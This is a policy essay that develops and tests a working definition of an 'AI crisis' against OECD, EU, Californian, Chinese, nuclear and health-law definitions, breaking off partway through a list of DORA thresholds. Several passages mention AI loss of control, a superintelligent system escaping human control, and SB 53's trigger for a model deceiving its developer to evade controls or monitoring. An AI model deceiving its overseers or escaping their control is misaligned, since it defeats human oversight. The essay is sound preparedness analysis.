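# Defining an AI crisis: cross-border reach, speed beyond any single authority, and uncertain attribution

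## What an AI crisis definition is for

"AI crisis" is a loose name for the most serious events involving artificial intelligence, those that ordinary procedures cannot handle. Governments, companies and researchers have begun to plan for such events without agreeing on what counts as one. Three features recur in their proposals: the event crosses national borders, it moves faster than any single authority can respond, and its cause or author is uncertain. No official body appears to have put all three into one definition. A definition that does so therefore combines several people's work, and it should be judged by whether it helps anyone act.

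Suppose card payments start failing one morning in Portugal, Kenya and South Korea. Within the hour, phones in all three countries receive emergency alerts. Some tell people to withdraw cash, others tell them to stay at home, and the agencies that run the alert systems deny having sent half of them. The payment processors share a cloud provider, and two of the processors also use the same AI system to screen transactions for fraud. The system's developer released an update overnight, which may have broken something. Someone may have attacked the cloud provider, with or without AI help. Or this may be an ordinary outage, with opportunists sending the fake alerts.

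The scene adapts one from Truby's *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*. Truby expects such an event to look at first like a generic outage or security failure, with AI's role emerging later, if at all. Truby also concedes that technical preparations are in fair shape. Infrastructure operators and cybersecurity agencies have runbooks for outages and intrusions, and in the example they would be using them by mid-morning.

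The trouble starts with what the runbooks don't cover. A central bank can press the processors to switch to backups, but it probably has no standing to ask a foreign AI developer what changed overnight. An AI regulator might, but it has no reason to ask until someone tells it that an AI system is involved, and nobody knows whether one is. Some of the necessary powers may not exist. According to TIME's *Preparing for an AI Emergency*, a London think tank found that British officials lack the emergency powers they would need in an AI-enabled disaster, and it wants officials to be able to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to models. Abroad, three governments have the same problem and no agreement on who calls whom. Boin (2018), in *The Transboundary Crisis*, describes such events as involving many administrative bodies, with none obviously in charge.

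Officials may not recognize an AI crisis when they see one, since they have missed much plainer crises. Boin notes that when the levees broke in New Orleans in 2005, federal authorities took more than 24 hours to understand that the city was under water. Officials can also mistake one kind of event for another. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers, 2017) retells Charles Perrow's account of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misread a warning signal and applied the correct procedure for a different problem. The actual problem got worse, so they applied the procedure again.

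### What an operational definition does

An operational definition is a rule that officials agree on in advance and that a duty officer can apply with the information available at the time. When an event meets it, the consequences attached to the definition follow without new negotiation.

Notification is the simplest of these uses. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that no operational criteria exist for deciding when to escalate an event, meaning to move it from routine or national handling to international coordination. Their proposal sorts events into those that warrant international mobilisation, an alert, or no international action. They stress that reporting duties, triggers and severity classes all inherit the limits of the definition they rely on. A definition that is too narrow excludes events in which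 AI mattered without being the immediate cause, while one that is too broad overwhelms the people who receive the notifications. In the payments case, a definition that required proof of AI involvement would keep the AI regulator out of the response all day, while one that covered every outage touching an AI product would have foreign ministries calling each other every week.

A definition's wording matters as much as its breadth. Under the EU's AI Act, serious incidents include infringements of legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights. A court has time to apply that test, but Gomez and colleagues doubt that anyone can apply it under time pressure. They recommend that regulators work out measurable proxies for such categories before an incident happens.

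Chatham House, the London policy institute, recommends contingency powers that take effect automatically under pre-defined trigger conditions. These include rapid requests for data, temporary restrictions on operations, and the opening of international channels, such as back-channels between governments and coordination through Interpol. It argues that complete improvisation would probably take too long, and cites the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a class of refrigerant gases, as an example of preparation. The United States led the drafting of the amendment years before governments were politically ready for it, so they could adopt it fairly quickly when they were ready in 2016. For AI, the information channel may matter most, because private companies hold most of the knowledge about how AI systems behave and fail.

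A less obvious purpose of a definition is to limit powers like these. Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers describe crisis as political by nature, since some people talk up a sense of crisis to push through measures they could not otherwise get, while others talk it down to keep things as they are. A written test agreed in calm conditions makes both moves harder. An official can use it to show that an alarming event is still routine, and a critic can use it to show that a minister has invoked emergency powers without grounds. The test cannot prevent abuse by itself, which is why Chatham House wants judicial limits and transparency rules around the powers. Much also depends on who decides whether an event meets the test.

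### Dictionary entries and scenarios

A dictionary definition has an easier task because it only records how people use a word, and people use "crisis" for almost anything. The political scientist James A. Robinson, in his 1960s encyclopedia entry *Crisis*, called it a "lay term in search of a scholarly meaning" and complained that a label covering nearly every situation does not help tell situations apart. The strategist Herman Kahn had laid out 44 precise steps from minor provocation to all-out nuclear war, but Robinson found them too narrow because they fitted only nuclear confrontations. Robinson was also dissatisfied with the old medical sense of crisis as a turning point, because it sorts every event into one of only two categories. Anyone on duty would also find that sense hard to apply, because people can usually identify a turning point only after it has passed.

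Robinson's entry separates definitions that specify the content of an event from definitions that name generic characteristics any such event would have. A list of AI disaster scenarios, which might include an engineered pathogen, a rogue trading system and a forged declaration of war, belongs to the first group. Such lists are useful for exercises, and Chatham House runs scenario exercises itself, but they make poor triggers because the event that happens is seldom the one on the list. For example, Louisiana prepared for massive flooding after Hurricane Katrina, and when Hurricane Gustav approached in 2008, the state evacuated New Orleans efficiently. Gustav spared New Orleans but knocked out power for nearly two weeks in Baton Rouge, the state capital and the site of the crisis-management centre, as Boin (2009) recounts in *The New World of Crises and Crisis Management*. Cross-border reach,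 speed and uncertain cause are generic characteristics in Robinson's sense, so people can check for them even in an event no one foresaw.

### Incident, hazard, emergency, crisis

The usual starting vocabulary comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on a review of more than 30 existing frameworks. They define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which one or more AI systems, through their development, use or malfunction, directly or indirectly lead to actual harm. The harm can be any of the following:

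- injury or damage to the health of a person or group, mental health included;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" but has not yet harmed anyone. Near misses count as hazards under this definition, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition of an incident. The paper also notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

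Both OECD terms are deliberately broad. An injury to one person counts as an AI incident, and copyright infringement during training may count too. Perset and Aranda add more serious grades but let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means. This breadth suits a reporting system, which aims to collect many events and learn from them.

The payments example raises a different difficulty. Failing card networks plainly disrupt critical infrastructure, so there is harm, but the event is an AI incident only if an AI system led to that harm, which is not yet known. The hazard category does not obviously help, because "could plausibly lead to" refers to future harm. It does not naturally cover harm that has already happened and that an AI system might have caused. The most widely cited definitions therefore leave the event unclassified until the forensic work is done. Truby's proposal avoids this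 by covering cases in which AI involvement is only suspected, or is one of several plausible causes.

Two further terms describe more serious events. An AI emergency is a fast-moving threat that needs urgent national or international action, and an AI crisis is the most serious level of AI-related event. Usage is not settled, and what Truby calls an emergency is close to what others call a crisis.

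### Threat, urgency and uncertainty

Researchers debated the meaning of "crisis" long before anyone applied the word to AI. In the early 1960s Robinson proposed classifying political decisions by the origin of the triggering event, the time available to respond, and the stakes. Charles Hermann, who was simulating foreign-policy crises, adapted this into a definition based on threat, short response time and surprise. Later writers often replaced surprise with uncertainty. The standard definition, from Rosenthal, Charles and 't Hart in 1989, describes a crisis as a serious threat to a system's basic structures or its "fundamental values and norms" that forces vital decisions under time pressure and high uncertainty.

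Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers explain those three elements. Threat means danger to something a community depends on or holds dear, such as safety, health or the rule of law. Urgency means that people feel they must deal with the danger now, which is why climate change and pension deficits rarely feel like crises to most politicians. Uncertainty covers what is happening, how it began, how bad it will get, what might work and how others will react. Boin and his colleagues add that people speak of a crisis while they might still avert the damage, and of a disaster once it is done. An AI crisis definition also needs to apply before the damage is done, because applying it only afterwards would be too late to help contain the damage.

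From about 2009 crisis researchers extended the idea. Boin's *The New World of Crises and Crisis Management* defines a transboundary crisis as an acute threat to several life-sustaining systems or infrastructures at once, where the causes or the remedies remain unclear. Such a crisis crosses geographical borders, spreads between sectors, and has no clear beginning or end. The SARS epidemic of the early 2000s spread from southern China to at least 37 countries while doctors still understood it poorly. It killed fewer than a thousand people but badly hurt travel and tourism. In *Managing Transboundary Crises*, Ansell, Boin and Keller (2010) examined pandemics, cyber attacks and prolonged infrastructure failures, and asked what administrative machinery governments would need when a crisis spills over their boundaries. Boin's 2018 article describes the transboundary crisis in terms that also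 fit an AI crisis: it escalates rapidly, confuses people about its causes, and has no clear owner.

The three features of an AI crisis are not new, but the AI definition narrows each of them, for good reasons.

A definition meant to trigger international coordination needs to specify national borders. In crisis research, a boundary can also be legal, organisational or professional, which has broadened the concept of a transboundary crisis. *Unpacking Creeping and Transboundary Crises*, by Mastroianni, Capano and colleagues, objects that almost every crisis ends up labelled "transboundary", and "creeping" (slow-building) as well. The objection is fair. *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers* (Hermann and Dayton, 2009) includes in its data the sieges at Ruby Ridge and Waco, though both took place inside the United States.

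Speed also has to be a separate condition, because a crisis that crosses boundaries does not always move fast. Margaret Hermann and Dayton coded 81 transboundary cases by how the policymakers involved perceived them. The policymakers saw a high threat in 77 cases but felt short of time in only 22 of those (29 percent), and only 15 cases combined high threat, short time and surprise. These figures are rough, because graduate students wrote the underlying case studies and the research team discarded about 30 percent of them as inadequate. They also measure how rushed policymakers felt. The speed condition in the AI definition is a little easier to check, because it depends on whether events are moving faster than a given authority can act.

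The AI definition narrows uncertainty the most, keeping only uncertainty about what caused the event and who was responsible. A power failure would not qualify if the government knew which storm brought down the lines, even if it had no idea how bad the failure would get. Singling out cause has some precedent. Pearson and Clair, in a 1998 article that appears in Boin's collection *Crisis Management* (2008), included ambiguity of cause in their definition of an organisational crisis, along with ambiguity of effect and of remedy. Hermann and Dayton's data also suggest that uncertainty and speed often occur separately. Policymakers were unsure what kind of crisis they faced in 73 percent of the cases they had anticipated and had time for, against 47 percent of the sudden and urgent ones. If AI events behave at all similarly, requiring both conditions will leave a much smaller set than either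 would alone.

The definition no longer includes threat, probably because the remaining features are all reasons one government cannot manage alone. A government lacks jurisdiction across a border, lacks time in a fast event, and cannot tell which of its powers apply when the cause is unknown. Threat explains why an event matters, but not why it needs several governments.

### A first draft

Put as plainly as possible, the working definition reads:

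An AI crisis is an event with a known or suspected AI role that crosses national borders, moves faster than any single authority can respond, and has an uncertain cause or author.

A single authority here means one government, regulator or international body acting within its own legal powers and technical means. Its response time is the time it needs to detect and diagnose the event, then authorise and carry out a measure. The last condition, attribution, involves three separate questions: whether AI was involved, which system and operator were involved, and who is responsible.

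Under this definition, the payments failure is not automatically a crisis, even though it crosses borders and its cause is unknown. If one central bank can get the processors onto working backups in twenty minutes, and the false alerts stop, the event has not moved too fast for a single authority and can stay with the people already handling it. It becomes a crisis if the backups run the same faulty fraud model and also fail, while new alerts go out faster than any one agency can declare them false.

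The draft can also count an event that most people wouldn't call a crisis and exclude one that they would. An anonymous AI-generated hoax about a film star could satisfy every condition by reaching forty countries before any regulator had opened a file, yet harm almost nobody. A hostile government could bring down the same payment networks with an AI-driven attack and claim responsibility within minutes. If investigators quickly confirmed the claim, the event would fail the test on attribution however much damage it did.

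## Existing definitions to start from

Existing definitions can help improve that draft. Three published texts propose definitions for the worst AI events. European and Californian legislators have defined smaller events, mainly so that companies will report them, and China has put AI on its list of national emergencies. Many other authors write about an "AI crisis" or an "AI emergency" without defining either term.

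### Three proposals for the most serious events

The wording closest to the draft comes from Truby, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI law at the National University of Singapore. Writing in TIME in December 2025, Truby defined an AI emergency as an "extraordinary event" caused by the development, use or malfunction of AI. The event must threaten severe harm across borders and be too much for any single country to handle. The definition also covers events in which people only suspect that AI played a part. Agreeing on it in advance would keep governments from arguing over terms in the first critical hours. Truby expects most incidents never to reach this level.

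Because the definition requires only a risk of severe harm, governments could apply it before anyone gets hurt. In the payments example, they could probably do so by mid-morning. The failure affects three countries, the harm could become severe, and AI is one of several plausible causes. It is still unclear whether any of the three countries could cope alone.

That question is about capacity, whereas the draft's criterion is speed. Suppose the hospitals of a small country rely on a foreign diagnostic model that has misread scans for months. The health ministry may lack the expertise to find the fault and the legal power to make the developer fix it, but it has time. A financial regulator may have every power it needs to halt a runaway trading system and still fail, because the damage takes four minutes. Truby writes about fast-moving crises and wants countries to exchange information within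 minutes, but the definition has no test of speed.

The phrase "any single country" also needs care, as does "any single authority" in the draft. Read strictly, Truby's phrase covers only crises that no country anywhere could handle alone. It would exclude an attack that overwhelmed Kenya if the United States could have handled the same attack. Truby almost certainly doesn't intend this, since the op-ed calls for technical help for countries without advanced AI capacity. A drafter can avoid the problem by specifying which authorities count, such as those in the affected countries.

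The larger difference is that the draft requires uncertain attribution, while Truby's definition only allows it. If the hostile government claims responsibility for its attack, the event is still an emergency under Truby's definition but is not a crisis under the draft. Truby's definition seems better on this point, although its wording is slightly awkward because it first requires that AI caused the event and then waives that requirement.

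Mai Lynn Miller Nguyen proposed a ranking in May 2025, in *What Is an Artificial Intelligence Crisis*, an explainer for The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. As Gomez and colleagues report it, the ranking has three stages:

- An AI incident is limited in scope. Responders contain it without much spillover, and people can recover from it.
- An AI emergency is a faster and more urgent threat that needs immediate national or even international intervention.
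- An AI crisis is the most severe stage, a disruption that causes large-scale harm and often spreads across borders or sectors.

Nguyen's ranking is meant to explain preparedness, defined as the capacity to stop hazards, incidents and emergencies from turning into a crisis, and to limit the damage if they do. Speed is therefore a feature of an emergency, which becomes a crisis if the response fails. The draft instead applies "crisis" to an event that is still moving faster than the authorities can respond, possibly before the harm is large, which is roughly what Nguyen calls an emergency. An official who had learned Nguyen's scale might wait for large-scale harm before declaring a crisis, even though a colleague using the draft already considered the event one and was seeking a response.

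"Often" also matters in Nguyen's wording. It makes crossing borders typical of a crisis but not required, so a collapse of hospitals, ports and banks inside one country could qualify.

The OECD's proposal is the oldest of the three. Perset and Aranda placed an "AI disaster" at the top of their 2024 classification, above the incidents and hazards described earlier. They reserve the term for a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may strain or overwhelm its "capacity to cope" with the resources it has. They adapted this from the definitions of disaster used by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the Red Cross federation. Truby, who also works from disaster law, applies a very similar capacity test to a country instead of a community.

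The effects of a disaster in this sense can be immediate and local, so an AI disaster need not cross a border and could affect only one town. But a disaster is a kind of AI incident, so the payments failure, however bad it became, again couldn't count as a disaster until the forensic work was done.

A second obstacle is that, for critical infrastructure, a serious incident requires a disruption that is both serious and irreversible. On a plain reading, a card payment outage that is fixed by evening is not irreversible. The event might still qualify if it caused a death or large enough losses, since Perset and Aranda count financial harm as harm to property. But an officer would have to find that alternative basis while the event was under way.

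The OECD text has two provisions worth borrowing. It says that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one, and it includes a "serious AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to a disaster but has not yet done so. A drafter could use the hazard category to allow early action.

*Name it to tame it*, the OECD's own account of the work, describes more than 18 months of discussion among experts and officials. The aim was to give regulators in different countries common reference points while leaving them free to choose their own scope. That freedom would be a weakness in a crisis definition, because Portugal and Kenya could both correctly apply it to the same event and reach opposite conclusions.

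### Thresholds in law

Legislators needed firmer wording, since companies face duties and penalties under it. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49) as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
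- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to meet this definition. That makes sense for a law meant to alert regulators to dangerous products, but the threshold is too low for an international crisis. It would cover a hospital AI system that contributed to one fatal misdiagnosis, which foreign ministers would not need to handle.

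The Act comes closer to the idea of a crisis in its definition of "systemic risk". Article 3(65) covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, may significantly affect the EU market, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build on it. But this describes a risk that exists all the time, so it can't be used to determine when an event has begun.

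The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has a more useful phrase. Companies that sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches when they establish, or suspect with "reasonable likelihood", that their model had a causal role. The draft needs roughly this kind of threshold for suspicion in its "known or suspected AI role", and at least some companies have already agreed to use it.

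California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and has the most concrete severity figures of any text here. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a frontier model (one of the largest models) will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

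The law requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", and this reporting threshold is distinct from the figures above. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The second is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury. The third is loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues identify this as the only AI-specific provision that works as a trigger without requiring a specified harm.

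Numerical thresholds like California's appeal to a duty officer, who can compare them with a casualty report. But the figures needed to apply them arrive late. In the first hour of the payments failure, nobody will know the losses, and lost sales may not count as property damage anyway. A billion dollars is also a far heavier loss for Kenya than for the United States, so if an international definition used one dollar figure, crises in rich countries would meet it more readily.

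New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version state legislators passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that bring it closer to California's law.

According to The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), SB 53 and the RAISE Act come closest to addressing an AI catastrophe, but legislators designed them for ongoing oversight, with annual safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and penalties. This criticism is mostly right. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which handles disasters, but the office's main duties under the law are to run the reporting channel and publish an annual summary from 2027.

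European law defines a crisis in a different statute, the Digital Services Act. Under Article 36, a crisis exists when extraordinary circumstances lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The European Commission can then require very large online platforms and search engines to take specific measures, initially for up to three months. Gomez and colleagues note that the Commission had never done so as of April 2026.

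Article 36 has no attribution condition. The Commission can ask platforms to limit the spread of the false emergency alerts in the payments example once it knows that the alerts seriously threaten the public, even if it does not know whether AI produced them. The best reason for an AI crisis definition to treat attribution differently is that somebody has to decide whether to bring in AI regulators and AI developers, whom Article 36 does not reach unless they also run a large platform. A suspicion of AI involvement is relevant to that decision, even without certainty.

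### China's emergency categories

Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* describes China as the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level. It reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security as a potential national disaster, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. National guidelines add severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response process.

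According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), an international group of AI experts, including Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan, called on governments in September 2024 to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. By December, a national standards committee, TC260, had released a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI services. It issued the final version in September 2025.

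Governments can avoid much of the work of defining an AI crisis by listing AI as a category of emergency. Officials already have procedures for events on the list, and they use a severity level to decide how much of the response to activate. Open Forum proposes that Australia make AI incidents an explicit category in its government crisis management framework. For a country starting from nothing, this is probably the quickest improvement.

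Categories and severity levels help a government decide how seriously to take an event and who should handle it at home, but not when to call another government. Someone also has to put the event in the right category, and the payments failure could go under cyberattacks, AI security or ordinary technical faults. TC260's guide covers generative AI services, so it might not apply to a fault in a fraud-screening model.

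### Authors who leave the term open

Many AI researchers worry most about loss of control, which also has no agreed threshold. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also found that AI companies' published safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and that experts did not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs.

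Lacking a shared definition of loss of control is worse than having a vague threshold for a well-understood event. Flood planners may disagree about what water level should trigger an evacuation, but they agree on what to measure. Somani and colleagues therefore want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and developers to set escalation protocols and practise them.

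The work continued some months later in closed-door sessions, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026). Experts discussed two priorities: diplomatic routes to red lines that governments could measure and enforce, and the institutions needed to prevent and prepare for serious incidents.

Truby has since written a second op-ed for TIME, about a superintelligent system that escapes human control. According to Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, Truby wants a UN-backed framework with clear warning signs and crisis triggers. The scenario is also a reason to reconsider the draft definition. If such a system escaped openly, everyone would know which system it was and who had built it, so the event would fail the attribution condition and not count as an AI crisis.

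*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) is more specific about time, defining preparedness as the ability to spot and prepare for "time-sensitive" national security threats that involve AI. Few other texts include time pressure in the definition itself. However, it is about what the US federal government can do, so it does not need a test for when an event is beyond what one government can handle.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), the Chatham House paper that proposed automatic contingency powers, approaches crises through examples. It mentions AI-enabled biological weapons and autonomous military systems, as well as past episodes such as the WannaCry ransomware attack, which spread around the world in 2017. Examples suit the paper's main question, which is how a crisis can push governments into cooperation before attention fades. They are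 not enough for the automatic powers, which take effect under pre-defined conditions that someone has to write.

People who run exercises can also manage without a definition, because the organisers choose the event. The Institute for Security and Technology ran a simulation in Washington in April 2025, which its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes under the heading of "AI-driven crises". An article in Crisis Response Journal advises readers to start by considering what an AI emergency could mean for them and their business. That is decent advice for a company, but it is no use to two governments that need a shared definition.

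The most distant usage is in *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, by the Canadian advocacy group AIGS. The group warns that leading laboratories could develop AI smarter than humans within 18 months, and that this could set off accidents, geopolitical tension, job losses, economic shocks and social unrest. The crisis here is a whole period of upheaval. A government might well need a strategy for it, but nobody could declare that it had begun and, days later, that it was over.

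### Why interdependence is not a condition

Speed, doubtful attribution and interdependence help to set an AI crisis apart from an earthquake or a chemical spill. Many organisations rely on the same few AI models, cloud providers and software suppliers, so one fault can reach all of them. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is an example of such a fault, though AI did not cause it. A faulty update from the security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks, and Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices.

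The draft has no condition for interdependence, and there are good reasons not to add one. Interdependence describes the setting of an event. The payment processors in the example may have shared a cloud provider for years before anything went wrong, and an officer can't use a condition that is met every day to recognize a crisis. Chatham House makes a similar distinction when it describes a "polycrisis" as slow-moving stresses, such as resource dependencies, meeting fast-moving triggers, such as technical failures or attacks. The EU's legislators also included the spread of harm along the value chain in their definition of a risk but not in their definition of an incident.

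The other conditions already cover the effects of interdependence. A fault at a shared supplier crosses borders and reaches every customer at about the same time, which leaves authorities little chance to react. These effects are also easier to observe than the interdependence itself. An officer can see that payment cards have stopped working in three countries, but finding out which companies depend on which model could take weeks.

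Because the draft leaves out interdependence, it excludes failures confined to one country, however severe the damage. For example, a country's hospitals, ports and tax office might all use the same AI system, which then fails in all of them at once. Nguyen's definition could include this event because it mentions sectors as well as borders. Excluding it seems acceptable if the definition is meant to bring governments together, since the country can still ask for help. A national definition should probably include the spread between sectors.

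Interdependence makes a poor entry condition, but it should be among the first things responders ask about, because the right response depends on it. Gomez and colleagues distinguish failures that share a common cause, such as the same underlying model, from failures that arise as systems interact. If both payment processors are failing because of one faulty fraud model, the developer can withdraw the update. If the fault is passing from one company's system to the next, somebody has to cut the connections between them.

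### How the definitions compare

The table compares the texts that offer usable wording against the draft's three conditions and severity. "No" means the definition does not require the feature, though an event that meets the definition may still have it.

| Definition | Crosses borders | Outpaces an authority | Uncertain cause or author | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, AI crisis | Often | No | No | Large-scale harm |
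| Truby, AI emergency | Yes | No, but exceeds a country's capacity | Allowed | Risk of severe harm |
| Perset and Aranda, AI disaster | No | No, but may exceed a community's capacity | No | Disrupts a community or society |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | No | No | No | A death, other serious harm, or a breach of rights obligations |
| California's SB 53, critical safety incident | No | No | No | Usually death or injury |
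| EU Digital Services Act, crisis | No, but affects a significant part of the EU | No | Cause is irrelevant | Serious threat to public security or health |
| *AI Emergency Preparedness* | No | Time-sensitive | No | Threat to national security |
| Somani and colleagues, loss of control | No | No | No | Potentially catastrophic |
| The draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Severity, in some form, is the only feature that all the published texts share. Only Truby requires cross-border reach, while Nguyen treats it as typical. Most of the others wrote for a single jurisdiction and had no reason to include it.

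Even fewer definitions mention speed. *AI Emergency Preparedness* refers to time-sensitive threats, and Nguyen treats speed as a distinguishing feature of an emergency, but none of the definitions compares the pace of an event with the time an authority needs to respond. Truby and the OECD paper instead base their definitions on whether a country or community can cope. That test is broader and has a long history in disaster management, so a drafter who prefers speed will have to explain what it adds.

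Unlike the other two features, uncertainty about the cause is not required by any published text. Truby allows for it, as does the EU code of practice for cybersecurity breaches, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, accepts alleged harms. Gomez and colleagues apply their escalation framework only when AI played a causal role, because they argue that an AI-specific assessment isn't justified otherwise. They then adjust for how confident the assessor is in that role. They and Truby disagree about how much evidence of AI involvement should be enough, but none of them thinks that an event should stop counting once that involvement is confirmed.

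Unlike every other definition compared here, the draft sets no minimum severity and requires that attribution be uncertain. A minimum would be easy to add, using either California's figures or the OECD's "capacity to cope" as a model. The attribution condition has no precedent in these definitions, so it needs either a stronger justification or weaker wording.

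## Writing the cross-border clause

The draft's condition that an event "crosses national borders" has several possible meanings, and the one the drafter chooses affects which governments hear about the event. It can mean that the event does damage in more than one country, which seems easy to check because an officer can count the countries where payment cards have stopped working. But people also call an event cross-border when all the damage is in one country and only the software is foreign.

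### Four meanings of "cross-border"

An event can harm people in several countries, or be caused in one country and do harm in another. It can be impossible to contain without action abroad. It can also permanently damage something in one country that other countries depend on.

Suppose an AI system runs a drug factory in Portugal. After a faulty update, it lets contaminated doses through for a week and then overheats the equipment, wrecking the factory for good. This one accident crosses borders in all four ways, and each gives Portuguese officials a different call to make:

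- Patients in Spain and Morocco have fallen ill. Portugal calls the health ministries there, which can recall the doses.
- The update came from a developer in Canada. Portugal calls the Canadian authorities, who can question the company and order it to preserve its records.
- The same system is still running other factories from servers in Ireland. Portugal calls the Irish authorities, who can order the hosting company to shut it down.
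- Brazil bought most of its supply from the factory. Portugal calls Brazil, which can't help with the accident but needs to find another supplier.

A clause that covered only harm in several countries would exclude Ireland, even though Irish officials may be the only ones who can stop the system. Covering only containment would include Ireland, but Brazil might then first hear about the shortage from its pharmacies.

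Authors define "cross-border" differently depending on their purpose. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, counts any AI harm whose "impacts, scale, or causal chains" extend beyond one state. This broad definition suits a paper about who should compensate victims. Tran's smallest example is an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, a US company, because ChatGPT had falsely linked the mayor to a foreign bribery scandal. The case raised hard questions about jurisdiction and applicable law, but it did not require urgent diplomacy. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, focus on escalation, so they check whether containment needs cross-border coordination and whether irreversible harm has consequences outside the affected country.

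Responders should look for a foreign cause, but the clause shouldn't require one, particularly because the draft also requires the cause or author to be uncertain. An officer who doesn't know what caused the payments failure can't know which country the cause is in. By the time investigators trace the fault to a developer in Canada, the event may no longer meet the attribution condition.

### How other fields wrote the condition

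Nuclear law has the purest cross-border test. Governments adopted a notification convention in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) covers any accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material and that "has resulted or may result in an international transboundary release". The release must also be one that could be "of radiological safety significance for another State", which excludes harmless traces. The country responsible for the facility must then notify "forthwith" the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the states that are or may be physically affected.

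The duty to notify does not depend on how severe the accident is at home. An explosion that kills fifty workers but cannot send radiation abroad does not trigger the duty, although the government may notify other countries voluntarily. A smaller accident near a border can trigger it.

Nuclear officials do not use their severity scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), to make this decision. The scale has seven levels, each about ten times more severe than the one below. According to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, governments use it voluntarily to explain events to the public and should not use it to trigger an emergency response. According to the IAEA's *The INES Scale*, this is because officials rate events retrospectively and the method omits much of what responders need to consider, such as the weather and the number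 of people living nearby.

An AI clause can borrow the words "may result", which let governments act before anyone abroad has suffered harm. The rest of the convention is harder to copy. It makes sense to give the duty to notify to the country with the damaged reactor, because that country will usually know first. With AI, the affected countries may notice first and the developer's government may hear about the problem from them, so the duty would work better if it fell on any government that discovers the problem.

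The International Health Regulations, the binding international rules on the spread of disease, add a requirement about the response. The current text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), defines a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that is "a public health risk to other States through the international spread of disease" and potentially requires "a coordinated international response".

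Countries must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) well before an outbreak reaches that level. Officials answer four questions: whether the health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO, so it must report a serious and unusual outbreak even if nobody expects it to spread abroad. A need for outside help counts as evidence that the impact is serious.

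Since September 2025, most countries have had a level above the emergency, the "pandemic emergency". Among other things, the disease must have spread widely to and within several countries, or be at high risk of doing so. The cross-border requirement is therefore stricter at levels with heavier consequences. This seems sensible for AI too, because emergency restrictions impose a much heavier burden than a notice between governments.

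Under NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on network security (available on EUR-Lex), a cybersecurity incident is large-scale if the disruption "exceeds a Member State's capacity to respond to it" or if at least two member states suffer "a significant impact". An attack on Malta alone can therefore qualify if Malta cannot cope. A large-scale incident can activate EU-CyCLONe, a network in which national cyber crisis authorities coordinate. According to the directive's preamble, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Recital NIS2 69*, such an incident may become a "fully-fledged" crisis if it stops the EU's internal market from working properly or seriously endangers people in several member states.

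The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, applies to banks, payment companies and other financial firms, and it comes with numbers. They appear in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). An incident is "major" if it affects a critical service and passes at least two of six thresholds, which include:

- more than 10 percent of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients, affected;
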